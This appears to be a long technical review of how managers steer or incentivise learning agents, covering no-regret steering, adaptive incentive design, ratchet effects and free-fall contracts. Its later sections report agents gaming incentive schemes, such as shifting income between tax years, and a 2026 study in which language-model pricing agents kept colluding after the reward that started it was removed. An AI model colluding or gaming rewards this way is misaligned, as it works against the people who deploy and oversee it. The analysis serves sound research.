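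These tests show that a manager can learn what each worker is good at and what it will accept. They provide much less evidence about managing agents that learn, because most of the workers followed a fixed rule of taking the shortest path to the nearest suitable location. In another test, Shu and Tian used 40 workers trained by reinforcement learning, ten for each resource. The manager took longer to learn but eventually did about as well as with rule-based workers. However, each of these workers had already learned to pursue a single goal, so the manager chose among trained specialists and did not change what they learned. The workers also faced no social dilemma, because each had its own separate decision problem.

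### Steering agents that have low regret

A different approach is to assume very little about how the agents learn, except that they learn reasonably well. The usual standard is regret, which is the difference between what an agent earned over $T$ rounds and what it could have earned by sticking to the best single policy:

$$\text{Regret}_i(T) = \max_{\pi_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[\, V_i(\pi_i, \pi^t_{-i}) - V_i(\pi^t_i, \pi^t_{-i}) \,\bigr].$$

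Here $\pi^t_i$ is agent $i$'s policy in round $t$, $\pi^t_{-i}$ are the other agents' policies, and $V_i$ includes payments. An agent is a no-regret learner if its average regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

In the Stag Hunt, one of Baumann and colleagues' test games, this can be enough to steer the players. Each player either hunts (cooperates) or gathers (defects). Both players hunting is one equilibrium, and both gathering is a second, worse one. Suppose the manager promises 3 to any player that hunts alone.

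| A player's move | Other hunts | Other gathers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gather | 4 | 2 |
| Hunt, no promise | 5 | 0 |
| Hunt, with the promise | 5 | 3 |

With the promise in place, a player loses exactly 1 each time it gathers, whatever the other does, so its regret for not always hunting equals the number of rounds in which it gathered. If each player's regret is at most $2\sqrt{T}$, each gathers in at most 200 of the first 10,000 rounds. The manager pays only when one player gathers and the other hunts, which happens in at most 400 rounds, so it pays at most 3 × 400 = 1,200, or 0.12 per round. Over a million rounds, the limit is 12,000, or 0.012 per round. The manager never has to find out how the players learn, and its average payment shrinks towards zero because hunting together is already an equilibrium.

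Brian Hu Zhang and colleagues first stated this steering problem in 2023, according to *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024). The 2023 paper allows agents to behave in any way, even adversarially, as long as their regret stays low. The manager must bring the agents' average policy to a chosen Nash equilibrium while its total payments grow more slowly than the number of rounds. If that equilibrium involves randomised choices, the manager must also be able to send the agents advice so that they can coordinate.

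### Working out how the agents learn

Huang and colleagues object that keeping regret low usually requires an agent to process its entire history, which people and simple programs often don't do. They study Markovian agents, whose next policy depends only on their present policy and the rewards now on offer:

$$\pi_{t+1} \sim f(\,\cdot \mid \pi_t,\; r + u_t).$$

Here $r$ is the raw reward, $u_t$ is the manager's payment rule in round $t$, and $f$ is the agents' learning rule. The manager has $T$ rounds, and its success depends on the agents' final policy and the total it pays.

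In the Stag Hunt, suppose each player currently hunts with probability $p$. Without payments, hunting is worth $5p$ and gathering $2 + 2p$, so the players learn to hunt only if $p$ is above 2/3. Below that, the manager can get them to hunt more often by subsidizing hunting by just over $2 - 3p$. This minimum is 0.5 when $p$ is 1/2 and falls to zero when $p$ reaches 2/3, after which the players keep learning to hunt without a subsidy. A larger subsidy would bring $p$ to 2/3 in fewer rounds.

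When the manager knows the learning rule, it can do this in far more general games. Huang and colleagues prove it for natural policy gradient, a rule under which an agent multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{\alpha A}$, where $A$ is how much better the action is than the agent's average and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The manager chooses payments that make $A$ proportional to $\log(\pi^*/\pi_t)$, where $\pi^*$ is the target policy. The update then becomes

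$$\log \pi_{t+1} = (1 - \kappa)\log \pi_t + \kappa \log \pi^* + \text{constant},$$

so the agent covers a fixed fraction $\kappa$ of the remaining distance each time. With enough rounds and large enough payments, the manager can get as close as it likes to its best outcome. The starting policy must give every action some probability, but the agents' estimates of $A$ can be wrong as long as they point in roughly the right direction.

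The target doesn't have to be an equilibrium, and the proof covers only the $T$ rounds of steering. Agents steered to a point that isn't an equilibrium are likely to drift away once the payments stop, as Baumann and colleagues' players did in the prisoner's dilemma.

Usually the manager doesn't know $f$, which was also the gap in Yang and colleagues' surrogate models. Huang and colleagues give the manager a list $\mathcal{F}$ of possible learning rules, one of which must be correct, and a simulator for each. It can practise on the simulators as much as it likes but gets only one attempt with the real agents. It looks for the strategy $\psi$ with the highest average score over the list:

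$$\max_{\psi} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}|} \sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathbb{E}_{\psi, f}\Bigl[\, \beta \cdot \text{goal}(\pi_{T+1}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{payments}_t \Bigr].$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how much reaching the goal counts relative to cost. The strategy $\psi$ can use the full history of payments and policies, so the manager can start cautiously and adjust to how the agents respond. If some strategy comes close enough to the goal under every rule on the list, a large enough $\beta$ guarantees that the best strategy also comes close under every rule. No other strategy can then improve cost or closeness under one rule without doing worse on the other measure or under another rule.

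If there are only a few possible learning rules, the manager can track the probability of each and base its payments on those probabilities. Huang and colleagues tested this in the Stag Hunt with agents whose learning rate varied randomly around either 0.7 or 1.0. The table shows the share of runs that ended within 0.01 of the best outcome and the average total payment.

| Strategy | Slow agents (0.7): success | Payment | Fast agents (1.0): success | Payment |
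| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Designed for slow agents | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Designed for fast agents | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Learns which they are | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

A manager that wrongly assumes its agents are fast pays too little and usually fails. One that wrongly assumes they are slow succeeds but pays almost 50% more than it needs to. The strategy that learns avoids most of this waste, though it still fails with 13% of slow agents. It may not have been trained well enough. It probably doesn't lack information, since the rates vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 and ten typical observations therefore favour the correct rule by odds of about 150 to 1.

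Tracking a probability for each possibility becomes impractical when there are many possibilities. In a second test, ten agents had no rewards of their own, and the manager benefited only if all ten chose the same action. Some agents learned more slowly once payments passed a threshold, which let them collect payments for longer. This slowdown was a fixed reaction in the simulation, not a plan to deceive the manager. Each agent had one of two thresholds or none, which made 59,049 possible combinations.

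Huang and colleagues split the task into an exploration phase, in which the manager chooses payments that best reveal the agents' types, and a steering phase, in which it assumes the most likely combination of types is correct. To identify greedy agents, the manager has to pay them enough to slow their learning, because a greedy agent paid less than its threshold learns at the same speed as any other. With payments chosen to reveal types, the manager identified them almost perfectly in 30 rounds, while random payments took more than 300. Its final results were close to those of a manager that knew the types from the start.

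### Very large populations

Neither kind of steering scales to thousands of agents if the manager has to track each one. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) uses mean-field games, which treat the agents as interchangeable. These games describe the population by its density, the share of agents in each state taking each action. An agent's reward can depend on this density, as a driver's reward depends on traffic, but its probability of moving from one state to another cannot depend on it.

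The method for a known target density $\mu^*$ pays agents for doing whatever the population does too little of. If the current density is $\mu$, the payments are

$$R(\mu) = \mu^* - \mu + \lVert \mu^* - \mu \rVert_\infty,$$

where the last term is the largest gap between the two and keeps every payment from being negative. Suppose 70% of drivers take one road and 30% another, and the manager wants an even split. The formula pays 0 on the busy road and 0.4 on the quiet one, an average of 0.12 per driver. At 55% and 45%, it pays 0.1 on the quiet road and the average falls to 0.045. At an even split it pays nothing.

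If the agents have no other rewards, the amount an average agent would gain by switching to the target is exactly the squared distance $\lVert \mu^* - \mu \rVert^2$. Over $T$ rounds, these squared distances therefore add up to at most the agents' regret. Common learning methods keep regret to about $\sqrt{T}$, so the average distance is at most about $T^{-1/4}$. Halving this guaranteed distance takes 16 times as many rounds, and the guarantee on average payments improves just as slowly.

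Widmer and colleagues then consider a manager that doesn't know how actions change the agents' states, so it can't tell which densities are possible. The manager considers every model of the environment that fits the data so far, finds the best policy under the most favourable one, and pays the population to follow it. Either the policy does as well as that model predicts, or the manager learns that the model was wrong. The manager changes its target only when the number of observations of some action in some state has doubled, because each change makes the agents start adjusting again.

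Widmer and colleagues also need a stricter assumption about regret because the targets change. An agent with low regret overall could do well early on and then badly for a long stretch, so they require low regret over every stretch of rounds, however the manager changes the payments.

Agents that already have rewards of their own are much more expensive to steer. The manager estimates those rewards and cancels them by topping up every action to the highest possible reward. Widmer and colleagues prove that spending beyond this top-up becomes negligible per round, but the manager has to keep paying the top-up indefinitely. If rewards can reach 10 and the manager wants an action worth 1 instead of one worth 2, it pays a top-up of 9 for that action, when just over 1 would be enough. Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that a cheaper scheme may exist. Their main results are proofs, without simulations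 to show how large the payments would be in practice.

### Estimating what agents want

Control theorists instead assume that the manager doesn't know the agents' costs, and that agents immediately respond to each incentive with their best response or Nash equilibrium. Ratliff and Fiez called this problem adaptive incentive design. The manager assumes a general form for the costs, estimates the details from the agents' responses and adjusts the incentives as it learns.

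Take an agent that chooses a number $x$ between 0 and 5 at a cost of $x^2 - 4x$, so its marginal cost is $2x - 4$. Without incentives, it chooses $x = 2$. If the manager charges 2 per unit, it chooses $x = 1$. A manager that assumes the marginal cost has the form $a + bx$ now has two equations,

$$a + 2b = 0, \qquad a + b + 2 = 0,$$

which give $b = 2$ and $a = -4$. To get $x = 1.5$, it should charge 1. Not every charge is informative, since the agent chooses 0 for any charge of 4 or more. The manager can tell when this happens, because the response is at the edge of the allowed range, and leave the observation out.

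With noisy data, the manager needs many observations and fits $a$ and $b$ by least squares. It also needs to vary the charge, because if it always charges close to 1, the responses stay close to 1.5, and many combinations of $a$ and $b$ fit them about equally well. Earlier methods therefore assumed that the incentives keep varying, so the manager never settles on the best one.

Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization*, show that the variation can fade. Their manager alternates between two modes:

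1. It measures how much information its observations contain, and compares this with a threshold that grows as $t^\gamma \log t$, where $t$ is the number of rounds so far.
2. If the information is below the threshold, it issues a random incentive and uses the response to update its estimates.
3. Otherwise, it issues the incentive that would be best if its current estimates were correct.

The squared distance between the agents' actions and the target, summed over all rounds, then grows no faster than $t^\gamma \log t$. This sum is the manager's regret relative to a planner that knew the agents' costs from the start. The proof requires $\gamma$ to be at least 2/3 and assumes that no agent's cost depends on what the others do.

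*A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) removes the second restriction and lowers the limit on $\gamma$ to 1/2. A smaller $\gamma$ means much less probing. If the number of random incentives were exactly $t^\gamma \log t$, a $\gamma$ of 2/3 would mean probing in 43% of the first 10,000 rounds and 14% of the first million. With a $\gamma$ of 1/2, the shares would be 9% and 1.4%. However, learning is also slower, because the squared error in the estimates shrinks as $t^{-\gamma}$.

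Regret in the later paper is a sum of squared differences in social cost. Squaring shrinks small errors, and the corresponding guarantee for the sum of unsquared differences is close to $t^{3/4}$, about the same rate as in the mean-field results.

### Agents that affect one another

The incentive in the later paper has two parts. If the manager wants action $x_i^\dagger$ from agent $i$ and wants to charge it $u_i^\dagger$ in total, the charge is

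$$p_i x_i + (u_i^\dagger - p_i x_i^\dagger).$$

The rate $p_i$ changes the agent's behaviour, and the fixed part in brackets makes the total correct at the target. The correct rate is the negative of the agent's marginal cost at the target.

In the main simulation, three players choose numbers between −1 and 1, and the target is 0.5 for each. The printed cost functions imply correct subsidies of 6.375 per unit for two players and 0.375 for the third. Because the net payment at the target is zero, the first two also face a fixed charge of about 3.19, which they earn back only by choosing 0.5 or more. A player might well refuse the scheme if it could, so the manager needs the power to impose it. Over ten runs, the errors and regret shrank at about the predicted rates.

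The mathematics requires the game to have exactly one equilibrium under every incentive of this form. Vasileiou and colleagues ensure this with a condition on how the agents' marginal costs change with their own and each other's actions. Their method therefore doesn't apply to the Stag Hunt or Escape Room, where the main difficulty is getting from a bad equilibrium to a good one. The method also requires continuous actions.

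When the agents' costs change randomly, an agent's response contains some of the same noise that the manager is trying to average out, so ordinary least squares gives the wrong answer however much data there is. Vasileiou and colleagues solve this by issuing each probing incentive three times and combining responses from separate trials, which cancels the shared noise. The regret still grows at the same rate.

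Assuming the wrong form for the costs is harder to fix. In one two-player game, the true costs involved sines and cosines, but the manager fitted polynomials. The error in its incentives levelled off above zero. More data can't remove that error, though the incentives in this example were still approximately right.

*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to games that run over many steps. The agents share a state, such as a level of pollution, which changes linearly with their actions, and their costs are quadratic. Before each season of $T$ steps, the manager announces a payment rate for every step, and the agents play the Nash equilibrium for the whole season. The manager knows how actions change the state but not what the agents want.

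Probing is less direct here because the manager learns from a random incentive only through its effects on the agents' equilibrium and on how the state changes. Zhang and colleagues prove that gradually reduced probing still reveals the agents' preferences, and that average regret shrinks to zero. Over time, taxes and subsidies also balance on average. The researchers illustrate the method with a simulated game about cross-border pollution.

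### Deep learners that are still training

A deep reinforcement learner rarely reaches its best response before the manager's next observation, which is a serious problem for adaptive incentive design. Suppose the agent with marginal cost $2x - 4$ learns slowly. After the manager raises the charge from 0 to 2, the agent has only moved from 2 to 1.8 by the time the manager records its action. The manager's equations give $b = 10$ and $a = -20$, so the manager concludes that the agent hardly responds to money. To get $x = 1.5$, the manager charges 5 instead of 1, and the agent eventually learns to choose 0.

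The corrections for noise don't cover slow learners, because they assume independent errors that average to zero, and a slow learner always errs in the same direction. The regret bounds could still apply if the manager waited for the agents to settle after each change in incentives, but then each of its thousands of rounds would require a training run.

The results for no-regret agents carry over better to deep reinforcement learners. In the Stag Hunt calculation, any player with low regret must hunt in most rounds, whether its policy is a table or a neural network. But there is generally no proof that a deep reinforcement learner will have low regret, so the manager can't count on it in advance. Low regret over every stretch of rounds is even harder to achieve for an agent that stops exploring as it trains.

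The definition of Markovian agents allows neural networks, but the proof that steering works covers agents that adjust the probability of each action directly. Many deep learners also reuse old experience or carry momentum from earlier updates, so their current policy isn't enough to predict the next one. The factories in the supply chain, for instance, learned by DDPG, which normally trains on stored experience.

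Huang and colleagues tested steering on agents playing a Stag Hunt on a grid. The agents had neural networks with thousands of parameters and learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. The manager saw only their recent behaviour, not their policies. With steering, the agents learned to hunt the stag together instead of settling for hares as they did without it.

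This is the best evidence here that a manager can steer deep learners while they train. But the researchers trained the manager for agents with a known learning rule, and hunting the stag was already an equilibrium. They tested unknown learning rules only on agents with two actions each. A harder test would use deep learners from an unfamiliar developer, with unknown learning rules, in a game such as Escape Room, where the manager can never stop paying.

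## How agents and managers exploit an incentive scheme

A manager that adjusts its payments to what agents will accept gives them a reason to act as if they need higher payments. The factories in the supply-chain study were naive learners, and Akatsuka and colleagues warn that cleverer agents might try to exploit the manager. The manager can also exploit agents that learn slowly, because they keep working for a while after their pay stops.

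### The ratchet effect

When a factory in a planned economy does well, the planner learns that it can produce more and sets a more demanding schedule, so the factory does better to hold back. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) studies this "ratchet effect" for a planner that cannot commit to a procedure for revising the scheme.

An agent in Escape Room can also gain by refusing an offer that it would profit from accepting. Suppose the agent loses 1 unit of reward when it pulls the lever, and a manager that doesn't know this offers an incentive of 1.1. If the agent accepts, it earns 0.1 a round and the manager has no reason to offer more. If it refuses for $k$ rounds, the manager may conclude that the agent loses nearly 2 by pulling, and raise the offer to 1.9. The agent has then given up $0.1k$, but it now earns 0.9 a round,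 0.8 more than under the first offer. It gains overall if the higher incentive lasts for more than $k/8$ rounds. For example, an agent that refuses forty times gives up 4, which it recovers in five rounds at the higher incentive.

An agent that discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per round, and expects the higher offer to last, gains from refusing if

$$0.8\,\gamma^k > 0.1\,(1 - \gamma^k), \quad \text{or} \quad \gamma^k > \tfrac{1}{9}.$$

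An agent gains by refusing for up to 20 rounds to get the higher offer if $\gamma = 0.9$, and for up to 218 rounds if $\gamma = 0.99$. The plan fails if the manager can turn to another agent and that agent accepts 1.1.

A manager can remove the agents' motive to hold out for higher offers by committing to pay 1.1 in every round, whatever the agents do. An agent then loses 0.1 each time it refuses, and refusing has no effect on later offers. Laffont and Tirole (1988) note that if the principal can commit and the agent's type is fixed from the start, the best long-run scheme is the best one-period scheme. But the manager can't use what it learns, so if pulling really costs an agent 1.5, that agent will never pull.

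A manager that can't commit to future incentives may learn very little about its agents. Gerardi and Maestri, in *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, study a firm that can offer only short-term contracts to a worker who knows his own productivity. When both are very patient, the outcome depends on how likely the worker is to be productive. If he is probably unproductive, the firm offers the same contract to productive and unproductive types and never finds out which one it has. If he is probably productive, the firm dismisses the unproductive type at the start.

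Partial commitment can help. Laffont and Tirole cite work by Baron and Besanko on a regulator that promises only to treat a firm "fairly" in the second period. Different types of firm can then reveal themselves in the first period, which is impossible with no commitment.

An agent can benefit from holding back effort even when it doesn't know how hard its job is. In *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, neither the agent nor the principal knows the job's difficulty, and the principal can't see the agent's effort. If the agent shirks, the principal sees poor results, concludes that the job is hard, and offers more generous contracts later.

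An ordinary reinforcement learner could discover by trial and error, without reasoning about the manager, that refusing early raises its pay later, as long as both happen in the same episode. The supply-chain manager saw each factory's previous orders before setting new rates, so a factory could in principle have learned this within its 52-week year. If a manager revises its payments only between episodes, the benefit of refusing comes in a later episode, while a naive learner tries to raise only its total reward within each episode.

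### Agents that mislead a learning manager

Agents can manipulate their payments even when the manager announces in advance how those payments will change. Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, study a manager that publishes its learning rule and follows it. The agent has a private type $\zeta$, a number that affects both sides' costs. In each round the manager computes an estimate $z$ of the type from noisy observations of the agent's past choices, and sets the incentive accordingly. The agent can deviate by an amount $m$ from the choice that would be best for it in that round.

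For one set of parameters in the paper, the formulas give the agent an expected cost per round of

$$\tfrac{13}{9}\,m^2 + \tfrac{1}{13}\,(z - 3\zeta)^2,$$

plus a constant. Deviating costs the agent something now, but it would like the manager to believe that its type is three times the true value.

Güçlü and colleagues limit the total squared deviation to a budget $C_T$ over $T$ rounds. The manager's regret is its extra cost compared with a manager that knew the type. In the worst case, regret grows as the larger of $\log T$ and $C_T$, but never faster than $T$. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero when there is no manipulation, but not when the budget grows in proportion to $T$.

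No learning rule of the kind studied can do better. If a rule could accurately tell two similar types apart, an agent of one type would gain by imitating the other. The manager can achieve the best possible rate with just a running average of the agent's choices, corrected for the effect of the incentives, and doesn't need to know the agent's budget.

In one of the paper's examples, manipulation helps the manager. The manager's learning rule underestimates the agent's type, and the agent partly corrects the error by trying to push the estimate up. But by the paper's formula, the improvement is at most about 0.3% of the manager's regret, and larger budgets make the manager worse off. The example also depends on a badly designed learning rule, so it offers little reassurance.

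*The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic about a regulator that pays travellers to cycle. The regulator infers each traveller's preferences from past trips and offers more to those who seem less willing to cycle. In simulations calibrated on travel choices in London, the regulator offered £0.90 a trip to people who seemed to prefer driving, £0.10 to those who seemed to prefer public transport, and nothing to those who seemed to prefer cycling.

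A keen cyclist would like the regulator to think that he prefers to drive. In earlier models of manipulation, he could simply say so without giving anything up. Here he has to behave like a driver, so he gives up bicycle trips that he would have enjoyed, and he collects the payment only when he cycles. In the simulations, he lost more by pretending than he gained.

Araldo and colleagues also prove that the gain from pretending in any round is at most

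$$R\,\sqrt{D/2},$$

where $R$ is the difference between what the pretender expects to get under the highest payment and under the lowest, and $D$ measures how far pretending changes the odds of each payment. The limit is lower when profiles are harder to tell apart. A regulator that is slow to classify people therefore personalises payments less accurately but is also harder to fool.

This result supports capping payments, since a cap reduces $R$. In the lever example, a cap of 1.2 would cut the gain from refusing from 0.8 a round to 0.1. The agent would then need forty rounds instead of five to recover what it lost by refusing forty times. But the manager could no longer hire an agent whose true cost was above 1.2. A looser cap, such as the limit of 2 that Yang and colleagues set in Escape Room, does little because it still allows the increase from 1.1 to 1.9.

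The London result depends heavily on the assumption that the traveller chooses one profile and imitates it in every round. He can't behave like a driver until the payment rises and then start cycling, the kind of switch from which the agent in the lever example profits. Araldo and colleagues defend the assumption as realistic for people, who rarely plan so elaborately. It is less convincing for a reinforcement learner, which is built to find plans that bring rewards later.

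### Shifting income between tax years

Zheng and colleagues found in 2020 that simulated taxpayers in the AI Economist learned to lower their total tax by alternating between years of high and low income instead of earning about the same each year.

This works when the tax rate falls at higher incomes, as the learned rates did above 160 coins. The table compares two tax schedules for an agent that earns 320 coins over two years. The first is an illustrative schedule that charges 50% on income between 40 and 160 coins and 10% on everything else. The second is the simulation's version of US federal income tax. The figures leave out the agent's share of the redistributed revenue.

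| Income in the two years | Tax with a lower top rate | Tax under the US schedule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 160 and 160 | 128 | 65 |
| 0 and 320 | 80 | 87 |

Under the first schedule, putting all the income into one year saves 48 coins because half of it is taxed at only 10%. Under the US schedule, where rates rise with income, doing the same adds 22 coins to the tax. This fits the later finding by Zheng and colleagues that agents did not game the US tax.

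The agents were ordinary reinforcement learners with no model of the manager. They could find the strategy because all ten tax years fell within one episode, so each agent's reward included the tax it saved.

Two possible remedies are a schedule with rising rates and a tax on average income over several years. But the learned taxes produced higher welfare than the US tax in nearly every comparison, even though agents gamed only the learned taxes. Switching to the US schedule to close the loophole would therefore usually have lowered welfare. The manager had trained alongside agents that were avoiding tax, so its score already reflected the avoidance, and it could choose rates that worked well despite it.

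### Orders nobody needs

The supply-chain manager pays factories for each part they order, whether or not anyone needs it, so a large enough subsidy would reward a factory for buying parts it will never use.

A subsidy makes needless orders profitable when it exceeds what a surplus part costs the factory, which is the part's price plus 1 for each week in stock. If the factory buys a part near the end of the simulated year and stores it for one week, the total is 3 for a part from the cheap supplier and 6 for one from the expensive supplier. A subsidy of only 3 per expensive part cancels the price difference between the suppliers. The manager could therefore encourage factories to switch suppliers without making needless orders profitable if it kept the subsidy on expensive parts between 3 and 6 and the subsidy on cheap parts below 3.

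The study is unclear about the scale of the payments, which determines whether the manager could pay more than this. If the payment formula uses orders between 0 and 1, the highest possible subsidy is worth 6 per part. That only just covers the cost of a surplus expensive part, but any rate above half the maximum makes surplus cheap parts profitable. If the formula counts whole parts, 1% of the maximum rate covers the cost of either kind.

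Needless orders would hurt the other factories too. The cheap supplier can make only 100 parts a day, so one factory's extra orders would delay deliveries to the rest.

There is no sign that this happened on a large scale by the end of training, when the payments were tiny. The risk is greater early on, before the manager has learned to avoid large subsidies.

Paying a factory for each item it ships on time would remove the problem, because retailers order a limited number of items. Shu and Tian's contract manager paid only for completed goals and did nearly as well as a fully informed manager.

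Paying for outcomes has its own drawbacks. A factory would lose money when its supplier was late, even if the factory wasn't at fault, so the manager might have to pay more to make up for the risk. Paying for outcomes also wouldn't prevent the ratchet effect. A factory could still ship late on purpose for a few weeks to make the manager think that punctuality needed a bigger bonus.

### Managers that exploit predictable learners

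Many learning algorithms choose whichever action has earned the most in total so far. Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024), in *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, show how a principal can take advantage of such an agent by paying it well and then stopping. In their main example, a success is worth 1 to the principal, and the agent has three options:

| Effort | Cost to the agent | Chance of success |
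| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Some | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Full | 1/2 | 1 |

A principal that always offers the same contract can earn at most 1/3 a round. It can pay 1/3 for each success and get some effort, or pay 2/3 and get full effort.

Now suppose there are 1,000 rounds, and the principal pays slightly more than 2/3 for the first 500 and nothing after that:

1. In the first half, the agent chooses full effort and earns about 1/6 a round, or 83 in total. Some effort would have earned it almost as much.
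2. When the payments stop, the running total for full effort falls by 1/2 a round. The total for some effort falls by only 1/6 a round, so the agent switches to that.
3. The total for some effort takes another 500 rounds to fall to zero. Until then it still looks better than no effort, so the agent keeps working for nothing.

The principal gets about 167 from the first half and 250 from the second. Its total of 417 is 25% more than the 333 it could get from the best fixed contract. The agent loses everything it earned in the first half and ends up with about zero.

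Guruganesh and colleagues call this a "free-fall" contract. They prove that when a project can only succeed or fail, the principal's best strategy against this kind of learner is always to offer one fixed contract for a certain share of the rounds and pay nothing for the rest.

The agent in this example has almost no regret, because no single action, repeated for all 1,000 rounds, would have earned it more than zero. Low regret, the standard used for steering, therefore doesn't protect an agent from exploitation.

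No swap regret is a stricter standard. An agent meets it if it could not have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. The agent above fails this test, because it would have saved 83 by choosing no effort every time it chose some effort. Against an agent with no swap regret, the principal can't beat the best fixed contract.

The trick also works much less well if the principal doesn't know when the relationship will end. If the principal stops paying too early, the agent stops working with many rounds left, while stopping too late gets the principal little free work. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that the possible advantage over a fixed contract shrinks towards zero as this uncertainty grows.

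Free-fall contracts don't always hurt the agent. In some problems, both sides do far better under them than under the best fixed contract. The agent may even do better with the simple learning rule than with one that has no swap regret.

These results are proofs about simple learners, but deep reinforcement learners also take time to respond when their rewards change. A manager whose score subtracts payments has an incentive to use the same trick, since cutting pay improves its score before the agents' behaviour gets worse. To protect an agent from the manager, its owner could ask for a binding contract with fixed payments, which also protects the manager from the ratchet effect.

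### The equality shortcut

Yang and colleagues' tax manager benefited from a similar delay when it briefly raised its score by making incomes almost equal, before production collapsed. The delay was especially long because the agents had learned to work in an economy without taxes. They were already producing a lot when the manager arrived, and it could redistribute their output before they reacted. In runs where the agents started with no training, equality instead fell at first while welfare rose, because the more skilled agents were learning to earn more. The manager could not exploit the delay in these runs because there was little output to redistribute at the start.

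The manager's meta-gradient accounts for only the next learning update, so it didn't help predict a collapse that continued for about 7,600 episodes after the early peak. In the 2020 AI Economist study, Zheng and colleagues redistributed all income equally, which produced a perfectly equal but very unproductive economy.

The manager corrected its mistake between episodes 25,000 and 100,000, when production recovered and equality stayed roughly constant. By the end of that period, its tax looked much like the US schedule, but with considerably lower rates on incomes between 39 and 84 coins. Agents also earned more before redistribution than they had at the early peak, although the manager's score was still lower than at that peak.

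The manager recovered because production was part of its objective and training continued for long enough, though the evidence for this recovery comes from a single run. If the developers had stopped training and kept the version with the highest score, they would have chosen the one that was about to wreck the economy. A safer approach is to hold each candidate tax fixed and let the agents finish adapting to it before comparing scores, but this requires much more computation.

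### Varied agents and collusion

A manager could also train against many kinds of agent, including some that try to exploit it. Huang and colleagues' steering experiments provide some support for this. Their manager learned to identify greedy agents, but those agents followed a fixed rule, whereas a strategic agent would look for new ways to exploit the manager.

Helou also describes some theoretical support from Liu and Ratliff (2024), who prove that a principal can have nearly the lowest possible regret even when agents keep their own estimates of what each action is worth and explore in any way they like. This result covers agents that behave unpredictably while they learn, not agents that mislead the principal on purpose.

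Ivanov and colleagues found in the small Coin Game that managers trained on one set of agents can fail with another, even when nobody is trying to exploit the managers. Training new agents to beat a finished manager is therefore a useful test, and it is easier than anticipating every strategy.

If several agents can pull the lever, competition normally defeats the ratchet strategy, because any one of them could accept 1.1 while the others hold out for more. Agents that collude can all hold out together, which leaves the manager with no one willing to accept 1.1. The manager could try to break up the group by changing the payments or replacing one of the agents.

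How easily collusion can be broken up may depend on the kind of agent. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites evidence that collusion is fragile among pricing agents trained by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, because each agent's policy fits the particular rival it trained with. In the paper's own experiments, agents built on language models kept colluding after the researchers removed the reward that had started it. When the researchers replaced one of the colluding agents but kept the reward, the remaining agent began colluding with the newcomer, even if the newcomer was a different model. With two of the three models tested, this happened faster than it did between two new agents. The agents' memory of earlier interactions kept the collusion going, and part of that memory was often enough.

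## Managers over language-model agents

An agent built on a language model can respond to a reward it has never received. When the prompt describes the reward, the model can take it into account in its next choice, whereas a naive learner has to collect a reward repeatedly before its policy changes. But the language model's weights, the numbers set by training, usually stay fixed. It adapts only to the record of earlier rounds in its prompt, and loses that adaptation if the record is removed.

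Findings about reinforcement learners may not carry over to language-model agents. Unlike those learners, a prompted model tries to earn tokens only because of an instruction in its prompt, which can conflict with the rest of the prompt and with habits from the model's training. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) cites an online shopping experiment by Phelps and Ranson in which stronger adherence to earlier alignment training could override what the user wanted. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) states that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it.

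### One model in charge of four others

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, tested a manager in a public goods game. Each of five agents gets 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor of 1.6 and the agents split it equally, so an agent that contributes $c_i$ ends the round with

$$\pi_i = 20 - c_i + 0.32 \sum_j c_j.$$

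For each token an agent contributes, it loses a net 0.68 tokens and the other four gain a total of 1.28. Each agent ends with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything and 20 if nobody contributes.

One of the five agents can be the manager. It sees every contribution, while the workers see only the total. Each round it can spend up to 10 tokens on punishments and 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment takes 3 from a worker, and each token spent on rewards gives a worker 3. The spending comes out of the manager's own payoff. Every agent, including the manager, is prompted to maximise its own earnings, so the manager has no instruction to serve the group.

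Even so, the manager can profit from rewarding workers. A worker that switches from contributing nothing to contributing everything gives up 13.6 tokens, and the manager can make up that loss by spending just over 4.5 tokens on a reward. The manager's share of the larger pool is worth 6.4 tokens, so it gains nearly 1.9. Its budget is enough to reward two such workers, and it would have to rely on the threat of punishment for the other two.

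The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus. Newer versions have since replaced most of them. Seyedin and colleagues began with agents alone and then added messages, mixed groups of models, a manager, a salary for the manager, less visible punishment, managers from a different model family, and elections. Groups played for 20 rounds.

### How much the manager added

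The table shows how often agents contributed anything when all five used the same model and had no manager. The average contribution out of 20 is in brackets.

| Model | No messages, first experiment | No messages, second experiment | Public and private messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 100% (10.0) | 100% (10.0) | 100% (19.9) |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% (9.95) | 99.5% (9.95) | 100% (10.0) |
| Gemini | 96% (12.0) | 55.5% (5.6) | 93% (18.5) |
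| DeepSeek | 64% (8.4) | 97% (9.7) | 100% (15.1) |
| Grok | 16% (1.5) | 4.5% (0.4) | 95% (19.0) |
| Qwen | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 62% (5.7) |

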